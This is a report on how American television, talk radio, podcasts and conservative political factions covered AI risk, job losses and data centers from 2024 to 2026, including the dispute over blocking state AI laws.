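A better count is now technically easy. For The GDELT Project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism*, published in June 2026, software read the on-screen text once a second and added up the seconds in which chosen words had appeared on the three channels since January 2025. The project counted words on subjects from inflation to the White House ballroom, but not AI. A count like this for AI would include captions about both Nvidia's share price and human extinction, so someone would still have to sort the results by subject.

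The Media Matters list gives a very rough idea of when conservative television became interested. It has three entries from 2024 and 2025, one of which is about race and hiring. In another, from September 2025, a host on the conservative channel Newsmax suggested that AI could replace about half of hospital employees. The list has seven entries from just two months in mid-2026. The increase may reflect Media Matters' interests as much as the channels' coverage, but it is consistent with the subject becoming prominent on these channels only when data centers became a political fight.

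### Alarmism and hype

Critics on the right and left have accused the media of exaggerating the dangers of AI. In *Apocalypse Now?*, an October 2025 column for Fox News, Kurtz (2025) wrote that the media were "suddenly freaking out". His main example was a *New York Times* essay in which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio worried that an AI would engineer a pathogen to wipe out humanity. Kurtz granted that the essay also quoted a more optimistic scientist from Meta, but thought readers would remember "the guy who can't sleep".

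He has a point about memory, but his evidence is thin. His main examples of apocalyptic coverage were an essay by a *Times* columnist and an article by a University of Chicago professor in *The Washington Post*, neither of which shows what the two papers' reporters were writing. He also mentioned a *Times* technology columnist who used AI to decorate rooms and make a turkey melt, so that paper's coverage was not all apocalyptic.

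Kurtz's column also shows how a warning can become more alarming when one outlet repeats it from another. The professor had written that some industry leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and that the data behind such estimates "remains mysterious". Kurtz quoted the caveat and then wrote, "So there's a 1 in 4 chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. He was partly joking, but by the end of the column he compared AI to Frankenstein's monster himself.

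Other critics object to where the warnings come from. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and argues that coverage should tell readers about the two communities that shaped the debate: rationalists, who try to reason more systematically about the world, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Trump's adviser David Sacks went further, blaming public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Naming a source's affiliations is good practice, and it should apply to optimists with shares in AI companies too, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are right.

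*The Daily Wire*, a conservative site, made a narrower complaint about the national coverage that a former Anthropic employee's warnings had received by September 2026. The site said the stories failed to mention how briefly he had worked at the company. If so, readers lacked a fact they needed to judge his authority. The site acknowledged that Fox had also interviewed him.

Critics on the left argue that talk of catastrophe helps the industry. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) collects headlines such as "Could AI pose a serious threat to our existence?" and argues that presenting AI as an unprecedented danger gives authority to industry insiders at the expense of democratic debate. If only a handful of experts can understand the threat, the public has to leave the decisions to them, and many work for the companies building AI. This worry about who gets quoted is reasonable,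 but it is harder to apply to academics such as Bengio or to warnings that ask for more public control over the companies.

A list of frightening headlines can't show how typical they were. The figures from Allaham and colleagues can, at least roughly and up to October 2024. Across all six countries, the sorting gives:

- 33% of the 31,252 downloaded articles described no effect of AI at all.
- 27% described effects but no harm.
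- 40% described at least one harm.
- Under 8% described a problem with the safety or reliability of AI systems, and this includes ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction.

Stories about catastrophe would count as misuse instead if they involved people using AI to build weapons. Even so, extinction did not dominate the news on these sites. Counting articles understates the influence of the most prominent ones, since a *TIME* cover counts the same as a blog post. McCombs and Shaw dealt with this in 1968 by analyzing major news items separately, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI.

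The same figures give some support to the opposite criticism, that the media promote AI uncritically, because three in five articles mentioned no harm. Leaving out harms isn't enough to make an article hype, though. A reporter covering a company's earnings has no particular reason to discuss deepfakes, and some of the articles were barely about AI. Coverage would be hype if reporters repeated claims about what a product could do without checking them, and the sorting didn't measure that.

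The same article can both promote AI and alarm readers about it, because a company's unchecked claims about how powerful its next model will be can read as an advertisement or a warning. In a 2018 study, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen called British coverage "an industry-led debate". A comparable American study for 2024 and 2025 would need to count who was quoted, how often they worked for AI companies and whether anyone in the article disagreed with them.

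## What did talk radio and podcasts say about AI safety and jobs?

By the spring of 2025, well-known conservative podcasters were disagreeing about AI. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts *War Room*, warned of mass unemployment and accused the people building AI of seeking eternal life. David Sacks, a host of *All-In* who was also advising Trump on AI, thought these fears were overblown. On the left, *Tech Won't Save Us* blamed bosses for how they used the technology. AI seldom ranked among talk radio's main subjects before 2026. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how much time talk shows spent on AI, so individual episodes can show which arguments hosts made but not how common those arguments were.

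### Who was listening

Coleman (2025), in *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, reported that 32% of American adults got news from podcasts at least sometimes in August 2025, up from 22% in 2020. The share was 39% among adults under 50 and 24% among older adults. More people, 44%, got news from radio, according to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*. Edison Research found that AM/FM radio's share of the time Americans aged 13 and over spent listening to spoken-word audio fell from 75% in 2015 to 39% in the last quarter of 2025, while podcasts' share rose from 10% to 40%. These figures include sports and entertainment as well as politics.

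Among openly partisan shows, conservative ones had far more followers. In March 2025, Media Matters' *The right dominates the online media ecosystem* compared 191 right-leaning and 129 left-leaning shows on eight platforms. The right-leaning shows had a total of 480.6 million followers and subscribers, and the left-leaning ones had nearly 104 million. Nine of the ten most-followed shows leaned right, including those of Joe Rogan (39.9 million), Ben Shapiro (25 million), Charlie Kirk (18.6 million) and Candace Owens (15 million).

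Media Matters, the liberal watchdog, presented the result as a warning. Gogarty (2025), in *Right-leaning online shows disproportionately reach a variety of audiences*, wrote that this environment lets Trump and his allies "easily spread propaganda". But the group explained its method in enough detail for readers to check how much the result depends on its choices. It classed 80 shows that describe themselves as comedy, sports or another nonpolitical category as right-leaning, including Rogan's. Without the self-described nonpolitical shows on both sides, right-leaning shows still have 237.5 million followers, compared with 60 million for left-leaning shows.

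The bigger problem is that follower counts don't measure how many people listen. The 320 shows had 584.6 million followers in total, far more than the population of the United States. Someone who follows Rogan on YouTube, Spotify and Instagram is counted three times, and fans abroad are included. Media Matters could also add up views on YouTube, and by that measure the right's lead was smaller, about two to one.

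The study also left out shows from the television networks and mainstream outlets, which had some of the largest audiences. Podtrac, a company that ranks podcasts by monthly audience, put two NPR news podcasts and *The Daily* from the *New York Times* in its top three for May 2025, according to the trade magazine Talkers. In Coleman's figures, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to get news from podcasts, at 33% and 32%. But among people who got news this way, 31% of Republicans trusted it more than news from other sources, compared with 15% of Democrats, so a conservative host may have had more influence over each listener.

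### How often talk radio took up AI

The closest thing to a count of coverage is a weekly chart in *Talkers* magazine of the ten most discussed stories in news and talk media. *Top News/Talk Media Stories for Week of August 5* (2024) attributes the chart to the magazine's "ongoing research". The chart gives ranks but not hours or numbers of shows, so readers can't tell how close the eleventh story came to making the list.

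AI did not appear in any of 11 weekly charts from 2025, which covered most of May, one week in June, four weeks in the fall and three in December. Several of those weeks had major AI news. Talkers' *Top News/Talk Media Stories This Past Week (October 20-24, 2025)* (2025), which covered the week of the call to prohibit superintelligence, listed a jewelry heist at the Louvre but not AI.

| Week | AI news | Talk radio's top story | AI's rank |
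| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 26–30, 2025 | Amodei's warning about jobs | Trump's budget bill and the national debt | not in top ten |
| June 23–27, 2025 | Senate about to vote on the ban on state AI laws | Aftermath of strikes on Iran | not in top ten |
| October 20–24, 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | Government shutdown | not in top ten |
| December 8–12, 2025 | Trump's preemption order | US seizure of an oil tanker | not in top ten |
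| May 25–29, 2026 | Pope Leo's letter on AI | Iran war | 8th |
| June 8–12, 2026 | Disputes over data centers | Iran war | 8th |

The charts may undercount talk about AI. The budget bill, which contained the ban on state AI laws, was still in fourth place when Talkers ranked the stories of late June. An hour spent attacking the ban would presumably have counted toward the bill's total. AI also came up in weeks when it missed the chart. WNYC's *Trump's Effort to Ban State AI Laws* (2025), a segment of Brian Lehrer's talk show on New York public radio, covered the preemption order the day before Trump signed it.

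Some of Talkers magazine's own writing about AI concerned the radio business. *A 20th Century Rulebook Officiating a 2026 Game* (Harrison, 2026) explained to hosts what recent rulings on AI training meant for playing news clips on the air. In May 2025, Talkers reported that a Georgia court had dismissed a defamation suit against OpenAI by Mark Walters, the host of *Armed American Radio*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real court case, and it invented a lawsuit accusing Walters of embezzling from a gun rights foundation. The journalist spotted the error and never published it, and Walters could not prove that OpenAI had spread a falsehood knowingly or recklessly. The magazine's publisher, Michael Harrison, complained that the ruling could give "big tech" "enormous, unbridled power" over reputations. Talk hosts have more to fear from this kind of harm than most people do, because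 their work depends on their reputations.

Talkers ranked "First Amendment Issues / Artificial Intelligence" eighth among the top stories of 2025, even though AI was absent from many weekly charts. AI may have ranked higher in other weeks, or it may have come up often without ever leading the news. The editors' own interest in AI could also have raised its ranking. Because the entry combines AI with free speech, it is unclear how much AI contributed to the ranking. The pairing suggests that talk radio treated AI partly as a free speech issue, as did the conservative websites that accused chatbots of censorship.

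Talk radio can also skip a subject altogether. Talkers magazine said in *2024* (2024), its review of that year, that the format concentrates on populist issues and leaves some "big" stories to other media. By the end of 2025, there was a populist version of the AI job loss story that should have suited talk radio.

AI appeared more often in Talkers' weekly charts in the spring of 2026. "AI / Data Center Controversy" ranked eighth in *Top News/Talk Media Stories This Past Week (June 8-12)* (2026), and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Church teaching, had ranked eighth two weeks earlier. AI was absent from the other three charts in that five-week period, so it made two charts out of five, compared with none out of 11 earlier ones. The increase could be chance, since two AI weeks placed at random among those 16 would both fall in 2026 about one time in 12, though it coincides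 with the growth of data center stories on Fox.

### How Amodei's warning spread

Podcasters covered AI stories that talk radio did not. After Axios published Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs on May 28, 2025, Bannon and Kirk both responded on their shows. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* reported that the warning had "rippled through the MAGA media ecosystem" that day, but Axios was describing the reach of its own scoop and quoted no other hosts.

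Bannon said "we have to get ahead of this" or there would be mass unemployment, "particularly among entry-level people under 30". He granted that AI "may have tremendous upside for man" but thought people had to review it before it spun out of control.

Kirk treated the forecast as a certainty. He told his listeners they would see "one of the most dramatic job displacements" and that it would be a top issue in the 2028 campaign. He later wrote on X that people who work with their hands "will likely be spared", while white-collar workers, who had increasingly voted for Democrats, would be the first to lose their jobs. He added that elites had been smug about their economic security for decades, and now their own children's jobs were in danger.

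The two men drew very different lessons from the same numbers. One saw unemployment as a threat to everybody's children, which would give the government a reason to act. Kirk saw it as a threat mainly to Democrats' children, which would give a conservative audience less reason to want rules for AI, and they may even enjoy the prospect. His version was awkward for him because he had built his career on recruiting college students, many of whom were studying for the jobs at risk.

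The Silicon Valley podcast All-In responded to Amodei's forecast three days later, on May 31, in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel* (2025). "EA" stands for effective altruism and "BBB" for Trump's "Big, Beautiful Bill". AI apparently took up much of the first 52 minutes, before the hosts turned to the budget. The show notes linked to a *New York Post* article about a jobs "bloodbath" that could push unemployment to 20%, the top of Amodei's 10–20% range. In one set of online notes on the episode, Sacks opens with AI "doomerism", and Amodei's forecast appears as a 10–20% fall in employment rather than 10–20% unemployment.

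Left-leaning shows that used the warning that week are harder to find. Former aides to Barack Obama host the best-known Democratic podcast, from Crooked Media. The description of that week's episode, *Trump Always Chickens Out*, lists tariffs, Elon Musk's departure from government, Harvard and Trump's pardons, but not AI. The hosts could still have mentioned AI in passing, and one episode is weak evidence about the left as a whole. *Tech Won't Save Us* ran a full episode on AI and jobs on September 4, more than three months later.

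Labor statistics could not yet show whether Amodei was right. Unemployment was about 4% when he spoke, but his forecast was for the next one to five years. On Fox Business, the conservative economist Stephen Moore blamed tariffs, rather than AI, for a weak jobs report on August 1. Bannon, who was warning of mass unemployment, called for "a MAGA Republican" to run the agency that produces the figures, Media Matters reported, and Trump fired the agency's commissioner.

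*All-In* returned to the subject on May 29, 2026, a year after its first reply, in an episode titled "AI Job Loss Narrative Flips". The show's links included a Fortune story about Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, walking back their job predictions. Sacks could fairly claim that the worst had not happened so far, though the forecast period had up to four years left.

### The religious argument

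Bannon's case against AI was as much religious as economic. While the Senate was considering the ban on state AI laws, Salon quoted an episode of *War Room* in which he called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse. He agreed with the executives that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". He said the people in charge of it did not believe in the tenets of the "Judeo-Christian West" and were pursuing it for eternal life, money and power, and he concluded that "it must be stopped".

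The eternal life comes from transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to escape human limits such as aging and death. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for *War Room* and wrote the book *Dark Aeon* about it, told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit, Allen thought he meant it "in a much more literal sense" than Allen would himself.

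This draws on an idea from computing called the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI becomes able to improve itself and humans can no longer control its progress. The mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 paper that compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected machines with greater than human intelligence by 2030. A secular reader can treat the singularity as a forecast to test, but Bannon saw it as something closer to a rival account of creation, with AI's own "Big Bang".

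Allen described a range of opinion among conservatives. At one end he put Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist who founded InfoWars, who he said took the singularity "entirely too seriously", and at the other, ordinary conservatives who knew or cared little about AI. In between, he saw many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims with "enormous apprehension". Allen campaigns on the subject and offered no figures, so his account is an informed guess about his own audience.

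Someone who thinks building a superintelligence is blasphemous would object even if it were perfectly safe and nobody lost a job. Safety tests, the remedy most voters preferred, would not answer this religious objection.

### Elites and their motives

Bannon and Kirk both attacked elites, but Bannon meant the people building AI, while Kirk meant the people losing their jobs to it. Bannon also had personal reasons to distrust the builders. He was fighting Musk for influence over Trump and had called for the government to nationalize SpaceX, and Salon suggested that AI might be part of that feud. Musk was easy to attack because he had said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and his social media profile had long shown him in armor with an occult symbol.

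The anti-elite argument relies on the elites' own predictions, which weakens it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money and win attention. If he is right, Bannon's warnings helped promote the people he wanted to stop. Acemoglu did not dismiss the technology, however. He had once expected that human-level AI might take as long as 60 years, but he now thought it could come sooner.

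Conservative hosts could cite surveillance to argue that AI is dangerous without relying on claims about superintelligence. In May 2026, Tucker Carlson accused Trump of encouraging data centers to support spying on Americans, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026). Carlson also made the fair complaint that nobody had tried to explain to the public "how this is going to be great for us". He said developers had instead promised to end people's jobs and autonomy, leaving "a slave state run by machines".

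### Jobs on the left

*Tech Won't Save Us*, which The Nation distributes, blamed a different culprit, bosses, for AI's harm to jobs. In *Will AI Kill Your Job?* (Marx, 2025), the host, Paris Marx, and the writer Brian Merchant discussed two questions that seem at odds: whether the AI bubble was about to burst, and how bosses were using AI "to kill jobs and degrade work".

Even if AI is overrated, employers can cut jobs because they believe the sales pitch or because AI gives them an excuse. For example, a publisher could dismiss four of its five illustrators and pay the fifth less to correct machine-made pictures, even if the pictures were worse than before. On this view, better models are not the main threat to workers, and a pause on superintelligence would do little for the illustrators, who would need bargaining power over how their employer uses the tools.

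Bannon and Marx could therefore both say that AI threatened workers while disagreeing about almost everything else. Bannon believed the executives' forecasts and wanted the technology stopped, while a listener persuaded by Marx and Merchant might dismiss the forecasts and organize a union. *Tech Won't Save Us* also covered data centers in Brazil, arguing that renewable energy firms were making unnecessary construction look environmentally friendly.

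Some conservatives proposed remedies similar to one discussed on *All-In*. Megyn Kelly argued in June 2026 that "the American public should have a piece of" AI, because children were not going to have jobs and adults would lose theirs, Media Matters reported. In their episode on Amodei, the *All-In* hosts had considered letting the government take equity stakes in companies it supports, in fields including AI, according to *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an automatic summary from the transcription company Speak. The hosts wanted to encourage growth, whereas Kelly wanted compensation for the people it harmed.

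### The optimists

*All-In* was closer to political power than any other show in this debate. Its four hosts are technology investors, and one of them, Sacks, stayed on the podcast after joining the White House, so listeners heard about AI policy partly from a man who had helped make it. In *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, Goldman (2025) traced Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley back to the support of podcasting investors and called the July 2025 launch of the plan "a surreal fusion of podcast and policy". The hosts then recapped the event for their listeners, including Trump's speech and its "best moments".

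Sacks explained his optimism in August 2025 by arguing that people who fear AI had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all its competitors behind. Instead, he said, the top models were "clustering around similar performance" (Fortune, 2025). He called the situation "Goldilocks". Fortune placed him near the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, between the alarm of Amodei and the optimism of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

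This is decent evidence that no company was far ahead of the others in 2025, but it has little bearing on jobs. If five companies sell equally good software that can do a junior analyst's work, competition will lower its price, leaving the analyst worse off than under a monopoly. The evidence also doesn't rule out the danger that several labs could lose control of similar systems at about the same time.

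Sacks also attacked the motives of the people giving the warnings. The title of the May episode included the phrase "EA Cult", months before he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) described as a supposed $1 billion plot. His theory doesn't explain Bannon's warnings, because Bannon despised Silicon Valley's philanthropists and had his own economic and religious reasons. Bannon made a similar argument about the people building AI, telling his audience that their beliefs were a cover for money and power, as Sacks had said of the people giving the warnings.

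### The split among conservative hosts in 2026

The disagreement spread as data centers became a national controversy. By November 2025, Bannon, Carlson and the activist Laura Loomer were warning that Trump's support for AI would cost Republicans the 2026 election, according to ABC News' *Inside MAGA’s growing fight to stop Trump’s AI revolution* (2025). Media Matters collected remarks from April to June 2026 and found right-wing media figures split, with 12 critical of AI or data centers and nine supportive. It gave no rule for how it chose the examples, so the totals do not show which side was larger.

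Few critics talked about human extinction. Kelly, who was "very worried about AI", complained that people did not talk enough about the "existential threat" to human life. Jones warned that companies were deploying AI "to make us obsolete", which could mean unemployment or something worse. None of the other critics clearly mentioned extinction, while at least five talked about lost jobs and at least four about surveillance. War did not come up either, although the Pentagon and Anthropic were then in an open dispute.

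The two camps disagreed mainly about China. Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, said that Chinese AI could hack every American bank and water plant, and concluded that "we don't have a choice". Glenn Beck asked listeners how they would feel about their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI. Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire accepted that there was a race but asked "what good is it to win" if the result was millions of poor Americans and a government with unlimited surveillance tools.

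They divided over jobs in a similar way, with each side focusing on a different group of workers. Mollie Hemingway, a Fox News contributor, sympathized with graduates who had booed speakers for praising AI, since they had paid for an education and now had "basically no job prospects". Brian Mudd, a guest host on *The Mark Levin Show*, argued that layoffs at famous technology companies make the news while hiring by small construction and air-conditioning firms does not. Mudd had a point about the news, but a data center needs far more builders than permanent staff, and a philosophy graduate can't easily move into the building trades. Greg Gutfeld of Fox expected AI to create as many jobs as it destroyed and compared it to the car. Shapiro went further and promised that AI would lower prices by raising productivity.

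Some of the factual claims on both sides were poor. Jones said that data centers were "stealing almost all the water". Peter St. Onge, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Bongino's audience that AI used "almost no water", and Shapiro said that almonds use a lot. Jones's claim is absurd. The comparison with almonds may be fair for the country as a whole, but it has little relevance to a town whose wells supply a new data center.

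Hosts at the same company, and even on the same program, disagreed. Shapiro and Walsh both worked for The Daily Wire, which had signed a partnership with the AI search company Perplexity in March 2025. Axios noted that Shapiro's show often cited Perplexity, so listeners had reason to wonder whether the deal influenced him, but it evidently didn't stop Walsh from taking the other side. On the *PBD Podcast*, Tom Ellsworth said that data centers "deserve the rap they're getting" for noise, water and power, though he thought laws could reduce the problems. His co-host Adam Sosnick suggested on the same day that the neighbors "might have to put on some earmuffs" or move.

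Joe Rogan, who had the largest following, appeared among the supporters. His guest Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called a data center "the most benign thing you could ever build". Rogan suggested that AI could find waste and fraud in the federal budget. Someone can want AI to audit the budget and still fear superintelligence, so these remarks don't show where Rogan stood on safety.

Media Matters' lists of critics and supporters mix several disputes. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya of *All-In* was among the critics because he saw "not a scintilla of evidence" that AI had raised the profit margins of large companies. His complaint that AI doesn't work well enough is quite different from Kelly's. Beck was among the supporters because he told listeners that they were wrong to oppose data centers, but he had also signed at least one open letter calling for limits or rules on AI development.

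## Which conservatives took up AI risk, and which opposed them?

On the right, populists, religious conservatives and defenders of states' powers took up AI risk. The best known were Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, and Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The accelerationists opposed them and had more influence in the White House. In 2025 the two sides fought mainly over whether to stop states from regulating AI. The populists and their allies helped defeat the proposal in Congress twice but couldn't stop Trump from pursuing it by executive order.

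### Republicans in 2024

The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its July platform. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it accused of imposing left-wing ideas, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage comes between cryptocurrency and space in a list of industries to promote, and does not mention jobs, children or catastrophe.

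Technology investors liked the promise. Fortune (2024) reported that Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's business partner, read it aloud on a podcast, called it "a good plan" and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Trump said little about AI. He mentioned it once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

Trump's running mate, JD Vance, made a populist argument against regulation. He told a Senate hearing in 2024 that some uses of AI were harmful, but that premature rules would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". Blackburn and Hawley shared his distrust of Big Tech, but a year later they concluded that the states had to be free to regulate it.

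### Four coalitions

The most detailed account of the factions is *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026), published by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. It describes four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. The last column of the table adds each coalition's position on blocking state AI laws, inferred from the votes, letters and statements described below.

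| Coalition | People in Mitchell's account | Main concern | Blocking state AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerationist | David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan, Marc Andreessen | Rules that slow development | For |
| Populist | Steve Bannon, Joe Allen | Jobs and the power of technology billionaires | Against |
| Pro-family | Michael Toscano, Daniel Cochrane | Children, family life and human dignity | Mostly against |
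| National security | Josh Hawley, Yusuf Mahmood | Chinese access to American technology | Divided |

Mitchell's map classifies arguments better than people. It puts Hawley with the national security conservatives, but Hawley also made the populist case about jobs and the religious case about human nature. Bannon belonged to the populists but, like the national security conservatives, wanted to keep American chips out of China. The map also leaves out the defenders of states' powers, who did much to defeat preemption.

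Tim Estes, who runs a company that uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the three critical coalitions made up "80% plus" of Trump's base, but he gave no source. Most Republicans told pollsters they preferred safety rules to faster development, but that is different from belonging to a faction. Fewer than half of Trump voters opposed using a military spending bill to block state laws.

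### The populists

Bannon told Mitchell that Trump was losing support over AI among young people worried about their careers. The article cites a 42-point fall in Trump's approval rating among Gen Z voters over a year, but that figure does not link the fall to AI. Allen, who covers transhumanism for Bannon's show, thought AI could not yet take Americans' jobs but might cause drastic losses if it kept improving. He wanted states to "throw sand in the gears" in the meantime.

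Hawley stated the populist position most fully on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Previous conferences had discussed technology mostly in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). Hawley opened by comparing the "tech barons" of Silicon Valley to Gilgamesh, the mythical king who sought a plant that would let him escape death. He argued that their transhumanism involves contempt for the limits ordinary people live with, and therefore for ordinary people themselves. He also cited Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and predicted that self-driving vehicles would replace the country's 3.5 million truckers "near instantly".

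His remedies went well beyond what most politicians in either party were proposing:

- Reserve most jobs for humans. Only humans would drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatments.
- Give people property rights in their data, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.
- Make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and have the government inspect the most advanced AI systems.
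- Bar harmful chatbot conversations with minors, and leave states free to act before Congress does.

Hawley mainly feared that AI would make a few people too powerful, and he said nothing about an AI escaping its makers' control. Someone who fears such an escape could still welcome his inspections. His ban on driverless trucks is much harder to defend, because it would give up any lives that safer driving might save. He continued to talk about AI, and *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), from his Senate office, quotes him presenting it as a test of the country's "great moral covenant".

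Greene's concern was more a fear of the unknown. She told The Daily Signal in June 2025 that even AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". In July, the day after Trump signed an AI order, she complained that it demanded rapid expansion with few guardrails, Wilkins reported in *Trump's Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI*.

Some of the populists' anger had little to do with AI. When Trump had technology executives to dinner that September, the activist Laura Loomer objected that Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates belonged in prison. Not all conservative media accepted the populists' factual claims. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, based on an interview with Bannon from the end of 2025, calls the complaint that AI drains the country's water "essentially fake". The writer, a co-founder of an AI company, took the threat to jobs more seriously because his firm had stopped hiring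 junior programmers. Bannon told him that AI was "the central issue of our time" but that "you can't get anybody to talk about it", which is consistent with what the polls found about salience.

### Religious and family groups

On May 21, 2025, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump a letter about AI, which had 18 signatories at the time, according to Fox News. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. In the letter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they supported tools that cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also warned against a world in which nobody needs to work.

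The evangelical leaders asked for very little. They wanted Trump to convene an advisory council that would include people of faith, and they insisted that America had to win the AI race, writing that "There is no alternative." Accelerationists could have agreed with most of the letter. Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that representatives of the Future of Life Institute, a secular AI safety group, had shared it with journalists. Critics could take this as a sign that the group was borrowing evangelicals' credibility, but the ministers had religious reasons of their own. They wrote that an intelligence that might surpass humans raised "profound theological and ethical questions". In January, the Vatican had warned that AI could become an idol.

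Groups that focus on families made more specific demands. Toscano, of the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell that Big Tech treated AI as fragile and in need of protection, when family life and children's well-being needed it instead. He proposed a working group on technology and the family, and a council to put religious Americans in touch with Trump's science adviser. Cochrane, of the Heritage Foundation, thought the disagreement was about values. He said that people who believe human nature is material and programmable will have a different idea of flourishing from people who believe in a soul. The 2024 platform had promised "human flourishing" without specifying which kind.

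Religious conservatives acted together to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. In November 2025, several dozen faith leaders, including the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and many rabbis, urged Congress to keep preemption out of the defense bill. They wanted a strong federal framework that added to the states' powers instead of replacing them.

### National security conservatives

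National security conservatives agreed with the accelerationists that the United States had to stay ahead of China, but many wanted to do it by keeping American technology out of China's hands. Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, and to stop American companies from investing in Chinese AI. They clashed with the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Supporters of the sales usually argue that a ban would push Chinese companies to build their own chip industry. Hawley replied that beating China meant limiting "their ability to leverage our own technology".

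UnHerd (2025) predicted in April that accelerationists would sometimes sound like China hawks while carrying on with business as usual. It noted that Meta kept releasing its models openly despite reports that China's military was using them. A fair test of anyone who cites China as a reason for deregulation is whether they still care about China when it costs them sales.

Concern about China did not clearly lead conservatives to support or oppose state AI laws, however. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wanted enough accountability to restrain "big tech elites" but not so much regulation "that we don't lose to China". Speaker Mike Johnson defended the ban on state laws on national security grounds. Estes's claim that this group had allied itself with the populists is therefore more accurate about chips than about the ban on state laws.

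### The case for speed

The accelerationists held the important posts. Fortune (2025) named Sacks, Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as the officials pushing for faster AI development. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Their main ally in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee responsible for technology.

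The opponents' best-known argument is about China. Andreessen said in 2024 that onerous rules would "deliberately hamstring" America while other countries pressed ahead. If AI becomes decisive for military and economic power, even a year's lead could matter a great deal, and a country that falls behind can't expect its safety rules to bind the leader. But this only justifies avoiding rules that slow development, and many state laws, such as bans on fake nude pictures of children, don't do that.

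A simpler argument is that regulation threatens growth. Trump wrote in November 2025 that investment in AI was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world and that the states were threatening it, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). Regulation also does harm that people don't see, because they can't identify, for example, a drug that would have arrived three years earlier without it.

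The accelerationists' most practical complaint was the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. If, hypothetically, obeying each state's law cost a company $50,000 a year, ten such laws would cost $500,000, which Google would barely notice but a small start-up might not survive. Another objection is democratic. A company can't easily build a different model for each state, so it may follow the strictest law everywhere, and Texans would then live under rules written by Californians. In his December order, Trump made this point in legal terms, arguing that some states were regulating beyond their borders.

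These arguments appealed to people without a commercial interest in AI. *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, an article in the evangelical magazine WORLD, stressed that the ban's advocates "were not all lobbyists for Big Tech". *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed a five-year pause on state AI laws.

Fifty different sets of state rules would be the worst case. Greene expected many states to pass few rules because their governors wanted AI jobs. The complaint about differing state rules is also a better argument for one national law than for blocking state laws, and whether to block them before a national law existed became the main dispute in Congress.

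### The ten-year ban

The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. The text that Fox News quoted barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI, existing or new, for ten years. Johnson pointed out that states could still use criminal laws and generally applicable laws. They could have prosecuted a fraudster who used AI, for example, but usually couldn't have enforced a law written specifically for chatbots.

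Greene voted for the bill and then turned against it. On June 3 she wrote that she had not known about the provision and "would have voted NO" if she had, the Washington Examiner reported. She had leverage because the House had passed the bill by one vote and would have to vote again after the Senate amended it. If nobody else changed sides, her switch would defeat the bill.

In *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Caldwell (2025) reported that Johnson cited classified analysis and said "deep blue states" might smother AI and leave the country exposed to China. Johnson promised that Congress would regulate AI itself. Greene answered that she hadn't read that bill yet, and asked whether she was supposed to destroy federalism in exchange for a promise.

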